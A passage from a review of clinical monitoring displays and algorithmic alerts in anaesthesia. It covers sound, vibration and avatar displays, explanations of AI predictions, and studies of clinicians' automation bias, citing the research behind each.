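These experiments assume that someone is looking at the screen. A brief from the American Society of Anesthesiologists points out that clinicians watching the surgical field may not immediately notice a critical display.

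### Sound

UXPA Magazine's *Auditory Displays in Healthcare* notes that people usually hear a sound whichever way they are facing and whether or not they remember to check. In operating rooms, the pulse oximeter already conveys a trend by sound, beeping with every pulse at a pitch that falls as the oxygen saturation falls. *Pulse Oximetry*, a 2026 review, cites simulations in which anaesthesiologists detected low oxygen sooner with a varying pitch than with a fixed one.

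Pitch conveys the direction of a change well but the current level poorly, because very few people can identify a note without another to compare it with, and background noise makes this harder. In *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display*, Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) therefore added a tremolo and a change in tonal brightness to mark when the saturation left its target range and when it became critical. Twenty experienced anaesthetists supervised a junior colleague, played by an actor, through simulated airway surgery while paperwork and interruptions distracted them.

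With the enhanced sound, participants detected every move into or out of the target range, in 3.3 seconds, compared with 73.2% of moves, in 27.4 seconds, with the standard tone and alarm. They also identified the new range correctly every time, compared with 57.1% of the time with the standard sounds. The screen showed the other vital signs but not the saturation number, so the comparison is fair for someone who cannot look up, but the benefit would probably be smaller for someone who can glance at a real monitor.

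Similar sounds could convey other vital signs. The patent *Method and means of physiological monitoring using sonification* describes a system that measures exhaled carbon dioxide and gas flow and converts them into continuous sound. In an earlier simulation, Sanderson and colleagues compared continuous sounds for breathing, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood pressure with a head-mounted display, which keeps the numbers in front of the wearer's eyes. Seven consultants and nine residents did a reading task while they supervised (reviewed in Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021, *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology*).

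| Display | Events detected (mean) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor with oximeter tone | 52% |
| With head-mounted display added | 75% |
| With continuous sounds added | 90% |
| With both added | 92% |

The improvement with the head-mounted display was not statistically significant, but with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a real benefit. When participants detected an event, they did so equally quickly with all four displays. Yet they believed they responded faster with the head-mounted display, which is a good reason not to judge a display by its users' impressions alone.

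Everyone in the room, including the surgeon, hears a continuous sound. Spoken cues would be worse, and *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, a paper on sounds for detecting heart attacks, rejects them because they interrupt conversation within the team. A more pleasant sound is not necessarily clearer. In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (2026) found that staff preferred the new alarm sounds but were no better at recognising an alarm's priority.

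### Vibration

A vibrating belt alerts only the person wearing it and leaves their eyes and ears free. In 2008 the Vancouver researchers randomly assigned 24 anaesthesiologists to treat a simulated case of anaphylaxis with or without such a belt. The belt group gave adrenaline after an average of 4.08 minutes, compared with 7.21 minutes for the group with only the standard monitor.

This result carries more weight than most in the field because it measures time to correct treatment, not just time to notice something. However, it comes from a single scenario, and the belt group's situation awareness was no better. The test of awareness may have been too crude to show a difference, or the vibrations may have prompted people to act sooner without improving their understanding of the patient. Acting sooner in this way helps when an alert is true but could do harm when it is false.

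Dosani, Hunc and colleagues (2012), in *A vibro-tactile display for clinical monitoring*, tested a vibrating belt during real operations. Trend-detection software tracked cuff blood pressure, the volume of gas exhaled per minute, peak airway pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide. Each vital sign had its own place on the belt, and the vibration pattern showed the direction of the change and whether it was small or large. Seventeen anaesthesiologists wore the belt in 57 cases and used a touch screen to record what they thought each vibration meant.

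Anaesthesiologists decoded 81% of the vibration signals from the belt. In the decoded signals, they correctly identified the vital sign 97.7% of the time, the direction 94.9% and the size 93.5%. According to Andrade and colleagues, they got the whole message right for 89.5% of the decoded signals, which is about 72% of all signals. Dosani and colleagues had expected 90%. An anaesthesiologist with both hands busy may have understood a vibration without entering it, so the true figure could be higher.

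Andrade and colleagues reported 530 alerts in total. The belt ran for an average of 75 minutes per case, so it vibrated about once every seven or eight minutes. This is nearly as frequent as the alarms Tsien counted at intensive care bedsides. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the anaesthesiologists acted on the signals or whether patients benefited.

People miss more vibrations when they are busy. In an earlier belt test that Andrade and colleagues describe, 15 anaesthesiologists and residents missed 2% of signals under a low workload and 17% under a high one. Under the high workload, they still identified 93% of the signals they detected. A busy clinician is therefore more likely to miss a signal than to misidentify it. Combining vibration with sound may help. In *SAVIOR ICU* (2019), participants identified the vital sign and the moment of change better with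 both than with sound alone, though they had no medical training.

Andrade and colleagues also describe a vibrating vest by Ferris and Sarter, which 16 anaesthesiologists used in simulated scenarios. Average detection time fell from 56.4 seconds with an ordinary monitor to 28.1 seconds with vibrating alarms, and to 14 seconds with a hybrid display that also gave continuous information. But the participants felt that the ordinary monitor and the vibrating alarms supported multitasking better than the hybrid did, and Ferris and Sarter suspect that this was because participants preferred what was familiar.

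Despite these results, vibrating belts have remained prototypes. Andrade and colleagues argue that designers must make such displays more comfortable before they are suitable for clinical use. Six of the participants in Dosani and colleagues' study said they could not wear the belt for a full working day, and users found Ferris and Sarter's hybrid vest uncomfortable. Devices worn on the forearm or wrist also conflict with the rule in British and Australian hospitals that staff keep their arms bare below the elbows.

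Unreliability and weak evidence are further obstacles. Dosani and colleagues had to exclude seven of their 57 cases because of technical failures. Several of the other belts and sleeves had been tested only on people without clinical training, or without an ordinary monitor for comparison, so hospitals have little reason to buy one. *Design and Validation of a Wearable Vibrotactile Interface* (Klunder, 2026) describes a belt that alerts a surgeon operating through a robot to problems in the room. Ten participants recognised its five vibration patterns with 96% accuracy while doing a practice task, but this belt too is a prototype.

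### A picture of the patient

The Visual Patient avatar has gone furthest into clinical practice. Researchers in Zurich developed it, and Philips sells it as part of its monitors. It shows vital signs as an animated figure whose colours, shapes and movements change with the readings. For example, it exhales a small, regular or large cloud depending on the carbon dioxide concentration. The idea comes from aviation, where a similar technique turns flight data into a picture of the view through the windscreen.

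Tscholl, who co-invented the avatar and may receive royalties from it, writes in the ESAIC article that more than 140 hospitals in 45 countries have it. He recommends using it alongside the ordinary numbers and waveforms, not as a replacement for them.

The avatar performed well in laboratory studies. Gasciauskaite and colleagues, from the same Zurich group, report that 32 anaesthesia professionals perceived a median of nine vital signs with the avatar and five with a conventional display in the same time. In another experiment, 38 anaesthetists could see the monitor only in their peripheral vision. They identified 12 changes with the avatar and 3 without it in one scenario, and 8 and 3 in a second. People can see colour and movement in their peripheral vision but cannot read numbers there, so the avatar directly addresses change blindness. Tscholl adds that in *Avatar-based versus conventional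 patient monitoring with distant vision*, participants recognised vital signs better with the avatar from 8 and 16 metres away.

The advantage was much smaller when teams had to treat a patient. In a simulation of three emergencies, 52 anaesthesia teams worked with the ordinary monitor, the avatar or both side by side. The main measure was how soon they performed critical tasks. With both displays, the hazard ratio was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.33), where a value above 1 means sooner. This shows that adding the avatar did not slow teams down appreciably, but not that it made them faster. The result for the avatar alone was inconclusive.

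Teams using only the avatar were more likely to say the correct cause of the emergency aloud, with a hazard ratio of 1.78. But they did not find the work easier, and they rated the avatar as less usable than the ordinary monitor. They had years of practice with the ordinary monitor and very little with the avatar, so the comparison may underrate the avatar.

If the ordinary avatar's exhaled cloud has three sizes, it changes only when the carbon dioxide crosses a limit. Like a threshold alarm, it would then not show a slow fall within the normal range.

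The Visual Patient Predictive extension draws predicted deviations over the avatar with a dashed white outline. The more often a prediction appears, the sooner the change is likely to happen. An urgent prediction flashes and appears for 3.5 seconds in every 7, an intermediate one for 3.5 seconds in every 14, and a non-urgent one, which is partly transparent, for 3.5 seconds in every 28.

In *Using Visual Patient to Show Vital Sign Predictions*, Malorgio, Henckert and colleagues (2023) showed 33 short videos to each of 70 anaesthesiologists and intensive care doctors. The doctors identified the predicted condition in 91.7% of videos, but got both the condition and its urgency right in only 74.3%. Some conditions were much harder to identify than others, and the doctors recognised a predicted low breathing rate only 58.1% of the time. Training would probably help, because the doctors improved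 during the session and six people who already knew the ordinary Visual Patient avatar had scored 94.4% in a pilot test.

The timing of the display is another problem, because a six-second glance has only about a one in three chance of catching any part of a non-urgent prediction: $(3.5 + 6)/28 = 0.34$. The chance is 68% for an intermediate prediction and 100% for an urgent one. This test did not measure how often clinicians would miss a prediction altogether, because participants could watch each video for up to a minute. Someone who looks up frequently would still catch most non-urgent predictions eventually.

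Two studies from 2026 tested a further extension, Visual Patient Heart, which shows heart rhythm problems and signs of poor blood supply inside the avatar. In *Using Visual Patient Heart to improve anaesthesia professionals’ ECG Interpretation*, 75 anaesthesia providers saw either a full 12-lead ECG or the avatar version for six seconds, about the length of a typical glance. They were right 78% of the time with the avatar and 42% with the ECG.

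This comparison gives the avatar an advantage because it displays the conclusion of a Philips detection algorithm, whereas the participants had to interpret the ECG themselves. Text naming the algorithm's diagnosis might have done as well as the picture, and if the algorithm is wrong, the picture will be wrong too. *Anaesthesia Professionals’ Perspectives on ECG Interpretation and Arrhythmia Situation Awareness* reports interviews with 41 of the participants, some of whom worried about relying on the system too much and losing their skill at reading ECGs.

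### From noticing to treating

Most of these experiments had between 16 and 75 participants and took place in simulators or at computer screens. They mainly measured how soon or how accurately people perceived a signal. The avatar results show that perception can improve greatly with little or no measurable gain in the speed of treatment, perhaps because teams in an emergency are already looking at the monitor. The main evidence that a better signal can speed up the right treatment comes from the belt in the anaphylaxis simulation.

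The participants also had good reason to believe the signals. All of Malorgio and colleagues' videos contained a prediction, and the Auckland anaesthetists knew they were looking for changes. A clinician whose alerts have a PPV of 27% might react differently to a vibration at the waist. With such software, a display that is hard to ignore could be a drawback, because it would make every false alert more disruptive.

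Studies now under way should fill some of these gaps, but the two publications described here contain no results. *Evaluation of visual patient predictive for enhancing level 3 situation awareness* (Hunn, Bruns and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised simulation at five centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United States that compares the predictive avatar with conventional monitoring. It will measure how many deviations clinicians anticipate, how many of their predictions are right, and whether the treatments they propose are correct. *Effects of Philips Visual Patient Avatar on vital sign deviations*, a protocol from 2026, will compare real operations before and after hospitals in New York and Zurich introduced the ordinary avatar, measuring the time that vital signs spend outside their limits and the number of audible alarms.

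### An alert for falling carbon dioxide

End-tidal carbon dioxide is the carbon dioxide level at the end of each exhaled breath, usually about 35 to 45 mmHg. It can fall because the ventilator is moving more air, which is often harmless. It also falls when the heart pumps less blood to the lungs, for example from bleeding or a clot in a lung artery. A leak in the tube that carries gas to the sensor can make the reading falsely low.

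Suppose a patient's reading has been steady at 38 mmHg and the ventilator settings have not changed. From 10:00 the reading falls by 1 mmHg every minute. A threshold alarm set to trigger below 28 mmHg would sound at 10:11. The trend software takes one reading a minute and uses a cumulative sum with an allowance of 1, a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 12. The sum passes the lower limit at 10:04, when the reading is 34, and the upper limit at 10:06, when it is 32.

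At 10:04 a downward arrow appears beside the carbon dioxide number, with the text "38 → 34 in 4 min" and no sound. At 10:06 the text changes to "38 → 32 in 6 min" and a short sound plays once.

| Part of the message | How the alert conveys it |
|---|---|
| Which vital sign | A tone used only for carbon dioxide, and the arrow's position |
| Direction | Two descending notes, and a downward arrow |
| Size | Text: 38 → 32 |
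| Speed | Text: in 6 min |
| Certainty | Arrow alone when lower, arrow and sound when higher |

The sound conveys only the vital sign and the direction of change, which wearers of the belt decoded best, although they decoded size only slightly less well. Speed appears in plain text because clinicians had trouble judging urgency from the timing of a display. The two levels of certainty also let the less certain alerts appear without sound. Staff in the study of redesigned Philips alarms similarly suggested making low-priority alarms visual only, but Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues caution that any such change has to meet patient safety standards. The drawback in this example is that someone who isn't looking at the screen learns of the fall two minutes later.

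Below the text, a graph shows the last 20 minutes, with a mark at 10:00 where the fall began. Its vertical axis runs from 20 to 50 mmHg, so the fall takes up a fifth of the height. Minute ventilation appears on the same time scale, so the anaesthesiologist can see at once whether a change in ventilation could explain the fall. If someone had turned up the ventilator at 9:59, the software could show the arrow without the sound.

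The sound plays again only if the reading falls by another 3 mmHg, which at this pace will happen at 10:09. The arrow stays until the reading recovers or the anaesthesiologist accepts the new value as normal. If the reading drops to zero within a breath or two, the tubing has probably come apart or the patient has stopped breathing, and the ordinary alarm should sound immediately.

A vibrating belt could replace sound in a noisy operating room. Andrade and colleagues describe a coding by Gomes and colleagues in which eight half-second vibrations grow weaker when a vital sign is falling. The position of the vibrations on the body matches the position of the vital sign's number on the monitor. Nineteen anaesthesia professionals identified at least 90% of these signals, but each signal lasts four seconds, much longer than two notes.

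A fair test of this design would give distracted anaesthesiologists the same detector with and without the sound. Some simulated patients should be bleeding and others should only have had their ventilator turned up, in proportions that match the alert's real PPV. The researchers would record how soon the anaesthesiologists found the cause and how many patients with a harmless fall received fluid or drugs they did not need.

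## Do explanations help clinicians tell a good alert from a bad one?

The carbon dioxide alert described above comes with a graph of ventilation, so the anaesthesiologist can see at a glance whether someone has turned up the ventilator. No single graph can provide such a check for software that predicts low oxygen from thousands of measurements. Designers often add an explanation instead, usually a short list of the measurements that raised the predicted risk most. Clinicians generally like these lists, but most experiments so far suggest that they help clinicians spot a wrong alert only a little or not at all.

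### Knowing the system and knowing the reason

An anaesthesiologist can understand how an alert system works in general without knowing why it gave a particular alert. General understanding covers what the software measures, what it compares the readings with, and where it tends to fail. Someone who knows that a heart rate detector uses only the ECG will doubt its alerts during electrocautery. An explanation of a single alert names the readings behind it, such as "heart rate 150, baseline 80". If electrocautery interference produced the 150, this explanation correctly states why the alert occurred but doesn't help the clinician recognise that the reading is wrong.

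Knowing how a simple detector works is almost enough to explain each of its alerts. For example, anyone who understands a cumulative sum can reconstruct the alert from the last few readings. Clinicians can't do this with a machine-learning model that has thousands of inputs, or with the Hypotension Prediction Index, whose features are secret.

*Attitudes of Anesthesiologists toward Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (2023) reports interviews conducted in 2022 with 21 anaesthesiologists at two German university hospitals. One argued that people who don't know how the data arise "can't know what kind of errors can arise." Most interviewees could say what artificial intelligence is, but few could name a use of it in anaesthesia, so they lacked the general understanding that this colleague thought necessary.

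### How SHAP divides up a risk

The usual way to explain a single prediction is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the dominant method in anaesthesia. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk.

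Suppose a model predicts the risk that a patient's oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower within five minutes, using only tidal volume (the volume of each breath) and body mass index (BMI). The patient has a low tidal volume and a high BMI.

| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4% |
| Low tidal volume only | 8% |
| High BMI only | 6% |
| Both | 16% |

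If the model learns the tidal volume first, that feature adds 4 percentage points, from 4% to 8%. If it learns the BMI first, the tidal volume adds 10 points, from 6% to 16%. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

$$\phi_{\text{tidal volume}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-4) + (16-6)\big] = 7$$

The same calculation gives BMI 5 points. The average risk and the two shares add up to the prediction (4 + 7 + 5 = 16). Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software uses shortcuts.

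The best-known example in anaesthesia is Prescience, which Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They trained it on records of about 53,000 procedures to predict the same fall in saturation. Prescience displays odds, so its factors multiply instead of adding up. In one example, the odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times the typical odds:

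$$0.75 \times 1.4 \times 1.9 \times 1.2 \approx 2.4$$

A normal pulse contributes the 0.75, low tidal volume the 1.4, high BMI the 1.9, and all the other features together the 1.2.

These numbers show how the model calculated the odds, but they don't establish what causes low oxygen. If a drug slowed a fast pulse to normal, the displayed odds might improve, but the drug would not bring any more oxygen into the patient's lungs. Low tidal volume is a more plausible cause, because shallow breaths can lead to low oxygen. The anaesthesiologist already knows this from physiology, and the 1.4 adds no evidence for it.

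The explanation also doesn't show whether the alert is correct. If a leak makes the tidal volume read too low, the explanation may still attribute much of the risk to low tidal volume. It would then accurately describe how the model produced a false alert. Lundberg and colleagues tested their explanations by changing a feature and comparing the change in the model's output with what the explanation implied. This is a sensible way to check whether an explanation fits the model, but it doesn't test whether the model is right about the patient.

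Even the size of the risk is easy to misread. If the typical risk is 1%, a display showing odds 2.4 times the typical value means a risk of about 2.4%, so more than 97 of 100 patients with that display would not develop low oxygen in the next five minutes.

### What clinicians ask for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units. The clinicians valued explanations, particularly for complicated patients and less experienced staff. But 12 of the 14 said they trusted a system more when it fitted their own reasoning, and 11 mentioned repeated experience of it being right. Nine wanted evidence that it worked. Six said accurate predictions mattered more to them than accurate explanations. These are counts of who raised each point, so those who didn't raise it did not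 necessarily disagree.

The interviewees also wanted short, optional explanations that fit into their existing work. One doctor said people use the tools that take the least effort.

Rahman and colleagues then showed the clinicians two patients for whom the software had correctly predicted deterioration. Two explanation methods had each listed the three main factors behind each prediction. For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the warning topped only one of the two lists. Explanation methods often disagree like this because they divide up the same prediction differently. Most of the clinicians did not mind, since they would examine the patient whichever list they saw.

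That is a reasonable attitude to an alert that only prompts a check. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so it could not show whether a plausible list would persuade clinicians to accept a false alert. They wanted a system that fits their own reasoning, which could make them more likely to accept one. An anaesthesiologist who already suspects bleeding will find "heart rate rising, pressure falling" convincing even when the real cause is an allergic reaction.

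For *Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design*, Helman, Terry and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 23 intensive care clinicians about a prototype display of instability risk. One physician liked having heart rate and blood pressure next to the risk score, because clinicians could quickly check the score against them. Another wanted to see a randomised trial before forming an opinion. Physicians worried that trainees would stop thinking critically, and a nurse disliked the display's recommended actions because people might follow them without considering the particular patient.

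*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports similar concerns among seven intensive care clinicians in Bristol. A resident doctor said a list of supporting factors would earn more trust than a bare statement that the patient could leave intensive care. Another clinician feared that a system offering three options would keep people from thinking of a fourth.

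The ten intensive care and emergency clinicians whom Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* also saw explanations as a way to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know what information the model lacked, which may be more useful for detecting a false alert than a list of what the model did use. If a message showed that the software had no record of the last hour's drugs, an anaesthesiologist who had just given one that lowers blood pressure would know to discount the alert.

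### Better predictions from a score and its reasons

Lundberg and colleagues ran an early test of whether such a system, Prescience, improves anaesthesiologists' judgement. They replayed recorded operations to five anaesthesiologists, who estimated the risk of low oxygen. For some cases the anaesthesiologists saw only the patient's data, and for others they also saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation. With Prescience, their average AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 when they predicted the next five minutes, and from 0.60 to 0.76 when they predicted at the start of the operation whether oxygen would fall at any time.

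Prescience alone did better still, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83. When the anaesthesiologists departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have helped them understand the risk, but evidently did not help them spot Prescience's mistakes. In a real operation they could also have examined the patient, which might have given them better grounds to disagree.

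Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, ran a similar test with predictions of low blood pressure in the recovery room. Nine anaesthesiologists each reviewed the same 192 anaesthesia records and estimated each patient's probability of a MAP below 65 mmHg after surgery. They then saw the model's risk score and the five features that contributed most to it, and could revise their estimate.

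The anaesthesiologists' AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone reached 0.82. They made mostly small changes to their estimates, perhaps because they had just committed to a number.

The researchers told participants that 12% of patients in the model's training data had become hypotensive, but chose the test cases so that about 33% had. This mismatch could have affected the participants' estimates. It matters less for the AUROC than it would for a measure of the accuracy of the percentages themselves, because the AUROC depends only on how the patients are ranked.

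The anaesthesiologists thought the score would be most valuable when it surprised them, such as when it flagged a patient they had considered safe. But they also doubted surprising scores, and the feature list did not resolve their doubt. One of them considered the listed indicators and still did not know whether to trust the model, saying, "I was not convinced I was entirely wrong."

Another clinician noticed that the model seemed to predict too much minor hypotension in teenagers and younger women, whose normal blood pressure is often low. This happened because the model defined hypotension by the same limit for everyone. A young woman with a usual MAP of 68 mmHg could easily fall below 65 without needing treatment. The prediction would be correct by the model's definition but of little clinical use. An anaesthesiologist who knew the definition could recognise the problem without a list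 of the features behind the prediction.

Neither experiment shows what the explanations contributed. Both groups saw the risk score and the explanations together, so the improvement could have come entirely from the score.

### Testing the explanation by itself

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of an AI system's advice from the effect of explaining that advice. In the experiment, 86 intensive care doctors were asked to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients without advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with a dose suggested by an AI system, and some with that suggestion plus a simple list of the features it was based on.

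| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 |
| AI suggestion | 90 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 |

The AI suggestion shifted vasopressor prescriptions compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. The average shift was the same with and without the explanation.

Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. Some complained that the listed features made no physiological sense, which may be one reason the lists had so little effect. There was no agreed correct dose for these patients, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much the advice changed prescriptions, but not whether it improved them.

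The effect of explanations is easier to judge in diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant. A benefit of less than one percentage point would be hard to detect in a study this size, and it would matter little in an operating room if reading the explanation took any time.

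### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight compared with other evidence. It can lead clinicians to act too readily on false alerts or to rely too much on the absence of an alert. To measure it, researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased ones. About half also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

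| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With explanations, clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they lost to the biased predictions, and that improvement may have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

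The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighted images offered as explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. Diagnosing lung disease from bones is a clear warning sign, but most clinicians have little practice in using such images to judge the software.

Explanations look somewhat better if the averages in the table are taken at face value. Without them, AI advice would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 20% of predictions were biased:

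$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} \approx 0.20$$

With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. The difference comes from small gains that may not be real, but it is the best case for explanations that these results allow. It also shows how important it is to keep wrong predictions rare.

Other experiments with wrong advice had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. In another, on choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations did not stop deliberately poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

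Experiments at a simulated bedside are closer to operating-room conditions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians received safe and unsafe recommendations for fluid and vasopressor doses, and changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the advice. Some of those changes were presumably improvements, so 46% is not a rate of automation bias. Physicians whose first prescription was far from their colleagues' average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so an unusual prescription does not reliably identify who needs protection from unsafe advice.

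### Wrong advice can still prompt a good decision

In October 2026, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues published *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an experiment with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. They chose complicated patients, for whom their AI system often gave poor advice. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the AI's recommendations.

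Physicians without advice chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommended treatment. That difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw a recommendation clearly did better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues expected less direct advice to encourage more independent thinking, so they gave other physicians either several options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Physicians given several options chose one of the best treatments 47.9% of the time, and those told what to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, so neither format helped. Some physicians were frustrated when they received opposing options with similar confidence. The study compared advice formats, not explanations, but it casts doubt on the idea that more information about the software's reasoning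 will automatically lead to better decisions.

The physicians who saw a single recommendation showed signs of automation bias. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not clearly larger for good advice than for poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away, such as the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These nearby choices were among the best treatments much more often than choices further from the advice. One physician described thinking longer about the patient because it felt as if someone were watching.

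An experiment that counts only whether a physician followed the advice would have classed these adjustments as rejections. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticise this measure in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, arguing that clinicians often use part of a recommendation and that a wrong suggestion may prompt a useful test. This applies especially to alerts during surgery, where the usual response is to look at the patient. An anaesthesiologist who checks the breathing tube after a false low-oxygen alert has not been misled. A false alert does harm when it leads to unnecessary treatment or to neglect of something more urgent.

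Clinicians can also agree with more alerts while getting worse at judging them. Suppose software gives an anaesthesiologist 100 alerts, of which 30 are true. The anaesthesiologist handles them first without explanations and then with explanations that make every alert sound more convincing.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted | 24 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
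| False alerts accepted | 14 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Agreement with the software | 38% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 56% |

To find out whether explanations help clinicians tell good alerts from bad ones, researchers have to report acceptance of true and false alerts separately. Otherwise, a manufacturer could advertise that explanations nearly doubled acceptance even if clinicians were also accepting more false alerts. Researchers should also record what the clinician did next, since accepting an alert could mean checking it or treating the patient because of it.

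### Showing how sure the software is

Six of the 14 clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. Tonekaboni and colleagues' interviewees regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested that software should report only results with very high certainty. Such a restriction usually means that some warnings come late or are missed.

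A stated risk is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the event follows about 20 of every 100 predictions of 20% risk. Palla and colleagues' model was well calibrated across its range. But calibration describes a group of predictions, and a 20% prediction can be less dependable for one patient than for another, because readings may be noisy or missing or the model may have learned from few similar patients.

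Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, discussed sketches of a display for software that predicts cardiac arrest within ten minutes with five clinicians in paediatric cardiac critical care. The clinicians cared less about how uncertain a prediction was than about why it was uncertain. They were used to gaps in the data, such as those left by a detached ECG lead, and could allow for them if they knew about them.

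The style of the display affected what they noticed. All five initially preferred a line with a plain error band around it, but when they used this sketch to discuss treatment, they talked mainly about the score and hardly mentioned its uncertainty. With a less familiar sketch, which made the more certain parts of the line stand out, all five discussed both. They distrusted a version with varying colour because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. The display that clinicians prefer may therefore not be the one that gets them to consider uncertainty.

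The clinicians also said that a rising risk would always prompt them to reassess the patient, however uncertain the estimate was. If they do reassess every time, showing uncertainty will not greatly reduce unnecessary checks, though it could still affect the decision to treat. Harrigan and colleagues discussed hand-drawn sketches with the clinicians but did not test whether any of the sketches improved decisions.

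If the low oxygen alert shows "risk 16%, range 5 to 35%", the anaesthesiologist has to guess what is uncertain. Showing "risk 16%, no reliable tidal volume for 4 minutes" instead identifies a problem that someone can fix. The detector for infants with pulmonary shunts goes further, since it can report insufficient evidence.

### Explanation or validation?

Lundberg and colleagues argue that hospitals have made little use of powerful models because nobody could interpret their predictions. On this view, clinicians need to know the reasons for an alert before they trust it enough to act. The interviews partly support this. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new, and less once clinicians have seen for themselves that it is usually right.

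The opposing view is that good evidence of accuracy is enough. Doctors use many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. An explanation also cannot make up for a model that is often wrong. One of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees said proof that a system outperformed all the clinicians in a similar hospital would compel trust sooner. The experiments favour this view, because predictions changed clinicians' decisions whether or not an explanation came with them.

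But validation results are averages, and a system that does well on average can do badly for some patients. Before their experiment, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested their AI system on records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Overall, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the treatments the doctors had chosen. In patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, this advantage disappeared and may have reversed. A clinician who knew only the overall result would have trusted the system too much when treating these patients, for whom advice is most welcome.

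Validation should therefore determine whether a department pays attention to a system at all, and for which patients. An explanation is for something narrower, giving the anaesthesiologist something to check when a particular alert comes. "Tidal volume down from 480 to 310 ml since 10:02" is useful because the anaesthesiologist can look at the ventilator, listen to the chest and find out within seconds whether the fall is real. "BMI 34" doesn't help, since it is equally true during real and false alerts. The experiments described here mostly tested general feature lists and highlighted images, so we don't yet know whether explanations designed for a quick check would do better.

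## Do algorithmic alerts improve patient care?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone changes the treatment in response and the change is beneficial. Researchers have tested this most often with the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). Patients whose anaesthesiologists use it usually spend less time with low blood pressure, but the trials have not shown that fewer of them suffer kidney injury, heart injury or death.

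### From alert to outcome

For an alert that predicts low blood pressure to benefit the patient, the anaesthesiologist has to notice it, believe it, and give a treatment in time. The treatment then has to prevent the low pressure, and preventing it has to spare the patient an injury.

Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients develop a kidney injury after a certain operation, and an alert precedes every fall in pressure. Anaesthesiologists notice 90% of the alerts, believe 70% of those, and treat in time after 80% of the ones they believe. That leaves timely treatment after about half of all alerts:

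$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.5$$

If timely treatment prevents 60% of falls in pressure, the alerts prevent about 30% of all such falls. If low pressure causes a fifth of kidney injuries, the alerts prevent about 6% of those injuries, or 4 of the 70.

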